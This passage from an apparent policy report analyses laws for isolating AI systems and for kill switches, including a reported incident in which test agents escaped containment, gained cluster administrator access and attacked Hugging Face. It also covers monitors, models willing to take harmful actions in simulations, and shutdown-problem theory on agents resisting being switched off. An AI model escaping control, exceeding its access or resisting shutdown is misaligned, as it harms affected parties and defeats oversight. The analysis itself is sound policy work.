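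Some tests are less realistic without live tools. AISI gave its agents internet access because a human attacker would have it, and a model that fails in a sealed environment might succeed outside it. Regulators could then underestimate the danger. AISI has responded by requiring a justification each time internet access is used and building finer controls over what agents can reach. A law could do the same and make live monitoring a condition of any exception to the air gap.

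The companies' recent experience gives some idea of the expense and delay that even partial isolation can cause. After the July incident, OpenAI paused some training and postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, while it rebuilt its defences. It reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic stopped some of its higher-risk training for several weeks. Earlier in the year, it had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Some of this expense and delay came from repairing old systems in a hurry, so a developer that designed for isolation from the start might face less.

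### All development, or only dangerous tests?

Requiring an air gap for all development would offer the broadest protection. It would make remote theft of the weights very difficult and guard against dangers that no test had revealed. But it would stop low-risk work, such as studying a small model or improving an existing product. Most commercial models also have to go online eventually, and the protection would end when they did.

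Isolation before release can still be useful. Developers often test a model without the safeguards that it has when customers use it. When OpenAI repeated its July test with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. A model may therefore be most dangerous before release, when developers know least about it and are deliberately bringing out its worst abilities.

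Isolating only the tests for dangerous abilities would cost far less than air-gapping all development. Developers already run these tests separately, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened the isolation around them. A law requiring this isolation would be easier to pass than one requiring a general air gap, since CSIS found that the state bills that became law were those that followed existing industry practice. But the law would also need to cover any training in which a capable model can run commands, because OpenAI's trouble began at that stage.

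This kind of isolation would not cover the agents that a company's own staff use every day, because they need access to its code and often to the internet. For those agents, companies have to depend more on monitoring. OpenAI estimates that if its current monitors had been running in July, they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Better-behaved models would also help, but developers cannot yet rely on them. When Anthropic simulated the conditions of its worst incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time.

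The evidence therefore supports requiring developers to isolate capable models whenever those models can run commands with their safeguards off, in training as well as in tests. The case for air-gapping all of a developer's work is much weaker. Weights need protection from theft throughout development, but a law can require that through security standards such as RAND's, without cutting every researcher off from the internet.

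## What would a law requiring an AI kill switch have to say?

Lawmakers have proposed kill switches for dangerous AI systems that have escaped the laboratory or are already in use by customers, because isolation cannot help in those cases. The US government improvised a kill switch in June 2026, when it used export controls to bar foreigners from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026). Officials cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards but published no specific finding. Anthropic objected that the flaw was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. It restored full access on 1 July, after training a filter that blocked the method.

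The order took the models offline within hours, but export law was not designed for shutting down AI models. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a statute would have to specify what must stop, who may order it, what evidence they need, how the company can appeal, and what must happen before the system runs again.

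Few laws settle even some of these. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stopping requirements in only seven: the EU AI Act, two Korean acts, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's AI law, and a California statute on labelling AI-generated content. Only the EU act, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean acts apply to a system in operation. The count overstates the gap, because thirteen of the forty are state laws on companion chatbots, and others, such as companies' own policies, could never have contained a binding rule. Still, none of the seven fully specifies when a system may resume.

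### Which systems the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It was still in committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before he joins the House Democratic leadership in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

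The bill has two tests of size. The first is that developing the system took more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million hours, enough to run about 20,800 chips for 100 days. A threshold in dollars goes out of date more slowly than a fixed number of operations, because developers need more computing to reach it as prices fall. Officials would still have to decide which computing counts toward the $100 million.

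Under the second test, the company must offer the system to others, through a hosted service or something similar, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this could exempt almost every new model, because a new model has no revenue from the year before its release and developers often replace their models within months. A court might instead add up the revenue from all of a company's large models, which is probably what the drafters intended. California's SB 53 avoids the problem by counting the whole company's revenue.

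The Department of Homeland Security could fix this, since the bill requires it to update both definitions within 90 days and then every year. Each update must consider how developers make their weights available. The bill currently hardly affects open-weight models, because it exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, and because a company that only publishes weights runs no service that it could stop.

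### Orders, appeals and fines

A covered company would have to keep the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference
- cut off all users
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down

The department would also have 90 days to write the detailed rule. It would have to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as gentler measures such as slowing a system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. Its voluntary standards on how to shut a system down are not due until day 180, so companies could face the duty three months before they received official advice on how to meet it.

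Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which can be any of the following:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

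The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining that an incident has occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate but could go as far as a complete shutdown. The company would then have to preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the department would verify.

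The bill requires an incident before the Secretary can act, but most of the listed incidents involve no damage, so the Secretary could often act before anyone was hurt. The definition of loss of control may be too broad, since it would cover an agent that changed one of its own safety restrictions to finish a routine task. Even at the rate of under 0.01% that Anthropic recorded for similar behaviour, there could be up to 100 reportable incidents per million outputs. Officials would struggle to find the serious ones, and a Secretary who disliked a company would nearly always have grounds for an order.

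The appeal is therefore important, but it is slow for the company. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and if the Secretary doesn't answer, the request is refused. A company that petitions at the last moment could spend a week under the order waiting for a decision from the same official who gave it. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, within 60 days.

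The fines can reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. A company that reported an incident ten days late and then ignored a shutdown order for five days could owe $120 million:

| Violation | Days | Highest daily fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late report | 10 | $2 million | $20 million |
| Ignored order | 5 | $20 million | $100 million |

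For a company with $500 million in revenue, that is almost a quarter of a year's sales. But $20 million a day comes to $7.3 billion a year, and a company whose models bring in more than that would take in more each day than the largest fine. The department might then need the Attorney General to seek a court order.

One exception could undo the central duty. A technical defect that leads to a violation does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Technical defects will cause many kill switch failures. Read literally, the exception would let a company escape any fine when such a defect made its switch fail in an emergency, as long as it repaired the switch by that deadline.

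The bill also has no procedure for proving that an order is genuine. TJ Marlin, chief executive of an AI security company, supports the idea of such a law but warns in Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* that criminals could steal the switch, fake an order or demand a ransom. A statute could require authenticated channels for orders and regular drills.

### Would it have applied in June and July?

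Congressman Ted Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to both the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models and the July break-in at Hugging Face. Its *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text is narrower because it requires that an incident has already occurred.

There apparently was no such incident in June. Someone had shown how to get around Fable 5's safeguards, but the model had not hidden anything, resisted a shutdown or hurt anyone. The Secretary could not have ordered a shutdown on that evidence, so the government would probably have had to use export law again. To cover a case like this, Congress would have to allow orders based on a credible risk. The bill already uses that phrase, but only to describe the gentler measures that companies might have to be able to take.

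The July break-in was clearly an incident in the ordinary sense, but the bill's definition excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left by the time they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's lawyer would point to the words "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and would probably have the stronger argument.

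The bill is also unclear about whether it covers unreleased models. Broadband Breakfast reads it as covering only systems that a company offers to others, which would exclude the main model in the July test because OpenAI never planned to release it. However, that requirement appears in the bill's definition of a company, not in its definition of a system. A company that qualifies because of one product might therefore have duties for all its large systems, including unreleased ones.

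The mismatch arose because the draft, dated 13 July, came eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. There was good reason to exclude tests, since testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and should not have to report every time they succeed. An amendment could keep the exclusion but end it as soon as a system affects anything outside the test environment. Another could state that the law covers unreleased models.

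### Stopping a training run

Other laws and proposals answer the five questions differently:

| Law or proposal | What stops | Who decides | On what evidence | Appeal | Conditions for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | A large commercial system, or access to it | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident has occurred | Reconsideration; federal court | Not specified |
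| SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | Training, the model, and altered versions the developer controls | The developer | Conditions it sets in advance | Not needed | Not specified |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A single high-risk system | A human overseer at the business using it | The overseer's judgement | Not needed | Not specified |
| Korea, Article 60 | An automated information service | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Recipient may refuse for good cause | Not specified |
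| UK new clause 12 (proposed) | A data centre, or an AI system in it | Secretary of State | Reasonable grounds to believe there is a catastrophic risk | High Court, once the minister enforces the order | Review and repairs |

Only California's SB 1047 expressly covered training. It would have required developers to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown" of the training run, the finished model and every derivative under their control. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed the same ability. Developers would also have had to set out in advance when they would carry out a shutdown, and to take account of any disruption it might cause to critical infrastructure.

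None of the four abilities in the AI Kill Switch Act explicitly covers training. An official might argue that "shut down" includes it, but a model early in its training may not yet have used $100 million of computing. The gap matters because OpenAI's agents first reached the internet during training. It is also one of the easier gaps to close, because developers regularly save copies of a model as it trains and can usually resume from the latest one. Halting a run wastes expensive machine time, but no hospital or bank depends on an unfinished model.

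Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting to its scope more than its kill switch. He wrote that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and would have applied strict standards to even basic functions. Much the same criticism applies to the AI Kill Switch Act, which also selects systems by cost, although the department could revise the Act's definitions to account for what a system can do.

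### Who may order a stop

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to build them so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then halt "in a safe state", which the Act does not define. Since the EU has postponed its rules on high-risk systems, the requirement will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

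This arrangement suits software that screens job applicants, because the person who sees the mistake can stop it. It suits a model with millions of users much less well, because each overseer controls only one business's use of it. No public authority may shut down a system itself. National regulators can order companies to withdraw or disable a high-risk system, and the European Commission can order the withdrawal of a general-purpose model, but the company has to carry out the order. Perez points out that the duty to act can also move to a firm less able to stop the system. If one firm puts its name on another's high-risk system or substantially modifies it, the legal duties generally pass to the new firm, while the original developer may still run the underlying model.

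Korea has the opposite arrangement. Under Article 60 of its 2020 Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people. This allows officials to act before anyone is hurt, which the American bill would not always permit. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an agency might order a company to use a function it never built. Several agencies could also give conflicting orders, or each could wait for another to act. Korea's newer AI act lets the minister order a company to end a violation but adds no power to stop a running system.

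Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension or recall. Perez considers this division the most complete in any national law he examined.

The American bill is right to name one official, because a company needs to know whose order to obey. It would be stronger if it also required the company to act on its own when it saw an emergency, as Vietnam's law does. As the bill is written, a company that detected a covered incident would have to report it within 15 days and be able to stop the system, but it would have no duty to stop the system until the Secretary gave an order.

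### Switching off the data centre

Under the American AI Kill Switch Act, an order would go to the company that runs the model. Perez counts at least six places where someone could halt an agent, and different firms often control them. None of the Act's measures applies directly to three of these places: the servers, the chips and the power supply. A British proposal started with the data centre instead.

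Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a shutdown power as new clause 12 of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with support from Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent members. UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) sets out the text. Regulations could have let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system in it, if an AI system had helped to compromise important networks and this posed a catastrophic risk to life, national security or essential services. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days.

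The clause required more preparation than the American bill. Data centre operators would have had to install the necessary equipment, maintain a secure channel for the minister's orders and hold regular emergency exercises, with criminal penalties for failing to do so. An operator could have asked the High Court to cancel enforcement measures or award compensation. But the clause applied only to AI systems available to many people in Britain or to essential services, so it would not have covered an emergency caused by an unreleased research model. Switching off a whole data centre would also interrupt service for customers with no connection to the emergency.

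MPs debated the bill on 16 June 2026 (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026), but the clause did not become part of it. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones then proposed similar powers, which he called a "vital safety net" (ITPro, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected the idea in September, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the same system remained available or in development elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026).

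That argument is good for a model running abroad, but weaker for a system in a British data centre that is attacking British networks, because shutting down the centre could end that attack even if copies existed elsewhere. In October the government proposed its own amendment, meant to help it understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes the amendment as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

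### Restarting a system

The AI Kill Switch Act has no rules for restarting a system after a shutdown. An order would last until the Secretary withdrew it or a court set it aside, and the company would not know what it had to fix. The Secretary would have little reason to hurry, since officials would be blamed for a second incident but not for the company's lost sales. Officials might also hesitate to order an indefinite shutdown, because a mistaken order would do more harm the longer it lasted.

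The British clause would have required a report on the incident, and measures to prevent another, before a data centre could reopen. It did not specify who would decide whether those measures were good enough. In June, Anthropic and the government had to work this out while the models were offline, and it took them 19 days. Their task was easier because the flaw was specific and a new filter could block it. If a model had been deceiving its monitors, the company might have had no comparable fix to offer.

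A statute could make an order expire after a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, unless the Secretary renewed it with written reasons. Each order would state what the company had to show before restarting, and an independent evaluator would test the repair. The company could then restore access in stages, as Anthropic did, so that a failed repair would affect fewer people.

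## Would a required kill switch stop a system in time?

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 shows how quickly a government can take a widely used AI model offline. Conditions were favourable because Anthropic obeyed, it controlled access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and neither model was attacking anything. An agent that is already doing damage is harder to stop, because someone must first notice the damage and identify the system causing it.

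### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to the company as saying that it had told the government about the release several times beforehand and nobody objected. On the night of 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got around the safeguards. Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A company source says they called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes, citing a threat to national security without giving details. The legal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

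The order even covered foreign nationals who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, and the company had no way to separate them from its other users. If a government wants to block only some users, the developer has to build that ability before the emergency.

Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that officials feared cyberattacks and unauthorised access from China. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* disputed the danger. As the company understood it, Amazon's technique amounted to asking the model to read software and fix the flaws, and had found only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes later tests in which several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could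 do the same.

These are Anthropic's own tests, and the government has not published its evidence. Officials may have had better reasons for concern than Amazon's example. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) notes that Britain's AISI found another way around Fable 5's safeguards within hours, and after two more days could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. It is unclear whether these findings influenced the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser, says Anthropic's chief executive had declined a request to fix or withdraw the model.

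Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic's new filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in return for the controls being lifted, Anthropic promised Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that it would look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

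The process took about a day from Amazon's warning and about four and a half hours from the legal order. That is quick for a flaw that might help a future attacker, but slow for an agent already at work. The malicious package that Anthropic's model published during a test reached 15 outside systems in about an hour.

A faster kill switch would not have helped against the attack by OpenAI's agents in July, because nobody knew which system to switch off. Perez recounts that Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Better monitoring might have given people more time to act. Perez cites an experiment by Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) in which a simple monitor caught about 95% of agents' violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened. An agent may take four steps in seconds, so a stop based on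 such a warning would have to be automatic.

### What stops harmful systems in practice

Perez also studied how often anyone stops an AI system while it is causing harm. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents using questions he had fixed in advance. He excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or 80%.

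His strict definition of a stop excludes a company withdrawing a product after the harm is complete. The 972 therefore include accidents that were over in moments, such as a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry that its cameras had not distinguished from the bright sky.

For each of the 972, Perez recorded why there was no stop. His three categories call for different laws:

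| Why there was no stop | Incidents | Share | What a law could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone could have stopped the system but did not | 340 | 35% | A duty to act |
| The technical means existed, but nobody had clear authority to use them or require their use | 506 | 52% | A power to order a stop |
| The technical means did not exist | 126 | 13% | A duty to build a switch |

On these figures, a law that only required developers to install a switch would have addressed about one in eight of the incidents. Similarly, companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers made 209 of the 241 stops that did occur, as when Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016. Automatic cutoffs inside the system accounted for the other 32.

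The pattern reverses for the systems that most worry supporters of a kill switch. The technical means were missing in 51 of the 64 incidents where the harm was physical, and in 30 of the 35 where the system acted by itself over many steps. But 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so they provide very little evidence about the agents that frontier developers now build. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped.

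The 80% figure is probably too high for AI in general, because stops that prevent harm are seldom reported. The classification is also uncertain. The two models' answers matched in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez settled the disagreements using rules he had set beforehand. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models' answers had matched, and changed five.

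The split between missing authority and missing technology is the weakest part. Perez has no measure of how well the models agreed on it, and he counted deepfakes and similar content as cases of missing authority, although nobody can reliably screen such content in advance. Counting those cases as missing technology would make the total much smaller than 506. Perez's finding that no incident was impossible to stop is also weaker than it seems, because he counted a stop as possible even when somebody would first have had to invent the technology.

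### Where a stop can act

A language model by itself only produces text. A separate program reads the text and sends the email or runs the command, using passwords and digital keys called credentials. That program is ordinary software, and its operator can shut it down whatever the model writes. An agent therefore has several possible off switches, and different companies usually control them. The table adapts Perez's list of places to intervene and adds the user's account:

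| Where | Who usually controls it | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| User account | The model's developer | One customer's use | The same person's use through another account |
| Credentials | The business using the agent, or the service it connects to | Access to that service | The agent's work through other tools |
| The agent's program | That business or its cloud provider | That copy of the agent | A copy started elsewhere |
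| The model's servers | The developer or a cloud company | All answers from that model on those servers | Instructions already sent; the same model on other servers |
| Chips | The chip maker or a regulator, if the chips have a control | Any model on those chips | Copies on other chips |
| Power supply | The data centre or electricity company | Everything in the building | Effects and copies elsewhere |

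Suppose an agent that buys supplies for a company starts placing absurd orders. Stopping the model prevents new decisions, but the program may still submit orders already waiting. If the company cancels the agent's access to the company bank account, the agent might still pay with a stored credit card. Cutting the power may destroy the records of what it has bought. None of these measures reverses a completed purchase, so Perez suggests that the law also require a delay before certain actions become final, such as holding a large transfer or keeping deleted files recoverable.

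Some researchers have proposed processors that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator regularly renews their authorisation. A system running on these chips would stop if the authorisation lapsed, even if nobody had noticed a problem. But whoever renewed the authorisation would still need evidence about what the chips were doing, and the control would not affect chips already sold without it.

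A single switch is not enough, mainly because a model can exist in many copies. Customers could reach Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as through Anthropic, so a complete stop had to cover all of them. Nobody can stop every copy of an open-weight model once it has been published. Ordering a company to delete its own copy is also hard to enforce. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete its face-recognition models, and relied on the company's sworn statement that it had done so.

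Shutting down a model may also fail to stop services that depend on it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, written for affected businesses, warns that a company may be using a model through a sales platform or programming tool without realising it. Some of these products automatically switch to a different model when the first is unavailable. This is convenient for customers, but a misbehaving agent could carry on with a new model after the government had stopped the old one.

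An effective stop may therefore need several firms to act together. The Conficker worm, malicious software that spread across the internet from 2008, is a discouraging precedent. Antivirus companies, domain registries and others had to cooperate to contain it, and one participant later said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything". A statute could impose duties on each firm in advance, but only on firms within its jurisdiction.

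### Would a system accept being stopped?

All these controls are easier to use if the system does not interfere. Being switched off usually prevents a machine from finishing its task, or as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A machine can therefore have a reason to interfere even if it does not fear death.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a robot would do better to leave its off switch alone. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a person, but it has incomplete information about how much a possible action is worth to her, a value called *U*. It can act at once and bypass the switch, propose the action and wait for her to approve it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

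Acting at once is worth the average of *U*. Waiting is worth the average of *U* multiplied by the chance that she approves an action of that value. Suppose the action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20:

- acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4
- waiting for a person who never makes a mistake is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8
- waiting for a person who stops every bad action, but also 60% of good ones, is worth 0.8 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.2

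The robot does better by keeping its switch when the person is reliable, because she stops it only when it would have done harm. If she stops it too often, it does better by disabling the switch, even though its only goal is to benefit her. In this example, the two choices are equally good when she wrongly stops half of all good actions.

That point moves sharply if the robot is more confident. The next table uses the same payoffs and still assumes that the person stops every bad action:

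| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect overseer | Share of good actions she can wrongly stop before the robot prefers to bypass her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 22% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by waiting for a person's decision if that person always decides correctly. If the robot is completely certain of the action's value, waiting is best only when the person is always right. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds, for several kinds of human error, that a robot facing a fallible person will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain what she wants.

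Developers cannot simply make a system as uncertain as possible, because it would then choose badly and be of little use. Sometimes a system should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. Their model also covers only one decision, in which the robot can learn what the person wants only from whether she presses the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, investigate for itself and then decide. Above all, the model assumes that the robot wants what is best for the person, which no developer can yet guarantee.

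In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley considers agents with other goals. He proves three theorems which, as Perez summarises them, show that agents meeting fairly modest conditions will often try to control their own shutdown button. An agent that distinguishes carefully between outcomes will rarely be exactly indifferent between running and stopping, so it will usually have a reason to block the button if it prefers to run, or to get it pressed if it prefers to stop.

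The more patient an agent is, the more it would sacrifice to avoid being shut down. Suppose an agent produces 1 unit of value each day it runs. If it cares about each day half as much as the day before, all its future days together are worth 1 unit to it, so it would sacrifice up to 1 unit today to avoid being shut down tonight. If it cares about each day 99% as much as the day before, its future days are worth 99 units, and it would sacrifice up to that much. Developers want patient agents because long projects require patience.

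A large penalty for disobeying a shutdown command would not guarantee obedience, since a large enough reward could outweigh it. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), conclude that obeying the command has to rank above every other goal, so that no reward can compensate for disobedience. Thornley, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent would have no reason to give anything up in order to run for longer.

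Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that these arguments need substantial further assumptions and evidence to show that a catastrophe is likely. He adds that the technical solutions inspired by these arguments make models perform considerably worse. Some current models have resisted shutdown in artificial tests, but nobody knows how often this would happen in ordinary use.

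A legislature does not have to settle this dispute, because it can require that a stop work through controls the agent cannot reach, such as credentials and servers. The agent's willingness to stop would then matter less. This would not be enough against an agent that can break into those controls, as OpenAI's agents did when they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. The operator should therefore keep the switch on a separate system and test whether agents can reach it.

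### The cost of stopping the wrong system

An effective kill switch also makes a mistaken shutdown more damaging. Anthropic said that the June order recalled a product available to hundreds of millions of people. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had lost access overnight, according to SiliconANGLE. A shutdown can be dangerous if it leaves a task half finished, such as moving patient records between two systems. When US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, they let aircraft already in the air land first. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities be able to maintain a minimum service without AI, which would make any shutdown less harmful.

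Governments could use the switch to pressure a company. The Trump administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to give the military unrestricted use of its models and was suing over being put on a Pentagon blacklist. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials accused the company of failing to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity, although the order's framework was voluntary. An official also said that any model as capable as Mythos would now have to go through the administration. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in the Miami Herald. None of this proves that the security concern was a pretext, but in three weeks the government had obtained promises about future models that no statute required.

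Courts offer limited protection. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the order as too broad, but the department replaced it with another that had the same effect. Foreign customers have even less recourse. Some European lawmakers called the June order a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI, according to Sobhan.

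Attackers could also misuse a kill switch. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. In 2017 investigators found malicious software in the safety controllers meant to shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant in an emergency. A kill switch for a model used by thousands of businesses would be a more valuable target than either. The system that checks whether a shutdown order is genuine therefore needs at least as much protection as the model.

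These dangers are reasons to limit the power to stop a system, but they do not show that governments should lack it. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz harshly criticizes the June order and denies that Amazon had found a real way around the safeguards. But he thinks the White House needs the power to take such a model offline for a good reason, with some deference in an emergency. The grounding of the 737 MAX supports his view. Regulators acted after two fatal crashes, before investigators had established the cause, and waiting for a full explanation would have put more passengers at risk.

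Officials should need more evidence for a longer stop. Suppose that taking a model offline costs its users and developer $100 million a day, and that it would prevent an attack causing $50 billion in damage. A 19-day stop costs $1.9 billion, so it is worthwhile if the chance of the attack is above 3.8%. A one-day stop, while engineers check the danger, is worthwhile if the chance is above 0.2%. The figures are invented, but they show why a law could allow a very short stop on weak evidence and require much stronger evidence to extend it.

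The calculation also assumes that the stop would prevent the attack. If attackers can get the same help from other models, stopping one will prevent little. Anthropic's tests suggest that they could get the help that the technique Amazon found provided from other models, and the government has published nothing to contradict those tests. On the public evidence, a day's pause on 12 June was defensible, but an outage of almost three weeks was not.

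## Should robots and other automatic machines carry a stop control by law?

Laws requiring stop controls on physical machines have long been common. From 1889 the British government could order railways to fit passenger trains with brakes that came on automatically if the connection between carriages failed. In 1893 the US Congress required interstate trains to have brakes that the driver could control from the engine. Perez traces this history through escalators, process plants and railways, because stopping each poses a different problem.

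### Escalators, chemical plants and trains

An escalator has the simplest kind of stop control, because the danger is visible and anyone may press the button. But on 27 February 2026, at Davis station near Boston, Steven McCluskey's shirt caught in the steps of an escalator and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee arrived. He died ten days later. The operator then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

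Making an escalator's stop button obvious also invites misuse, and a needless emergency stop can injure riders. London's railway byelaws therefore make it an offence to press the button without reasonable cause. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicizing its buttons because it feared pranks. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider.

A chemical plant may hold material under pressure or in the middle of a reaction, and cutting the power at the wrong moment can release that material. Operators and automatic systems therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order, bringing it to a safe state in which it can remain without harming anyone. US law reserves emergency shutdown for "qualified operators", although another worker may notice the danger first. After a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, in 2012, the state required refineries to let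 any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one.

A railway needs a stop control that also reaches other trains, because a stationary train endangers the one behind it. In 1898 London's Metropolitan Railway told the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and fix small explosive charges to the rail. A driver whose train set one off had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

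Passengers on modern British trains have an alarm, but it does not always apply the brakes. Between stations, the driver decides whether to stop immediately or continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park on the London Underground, and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked as designed, but nobody told the passengers that it had, and the doors stayed shut. About thirteen people, including children, climbed out onto the track.

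### What the law requires of industrial robots

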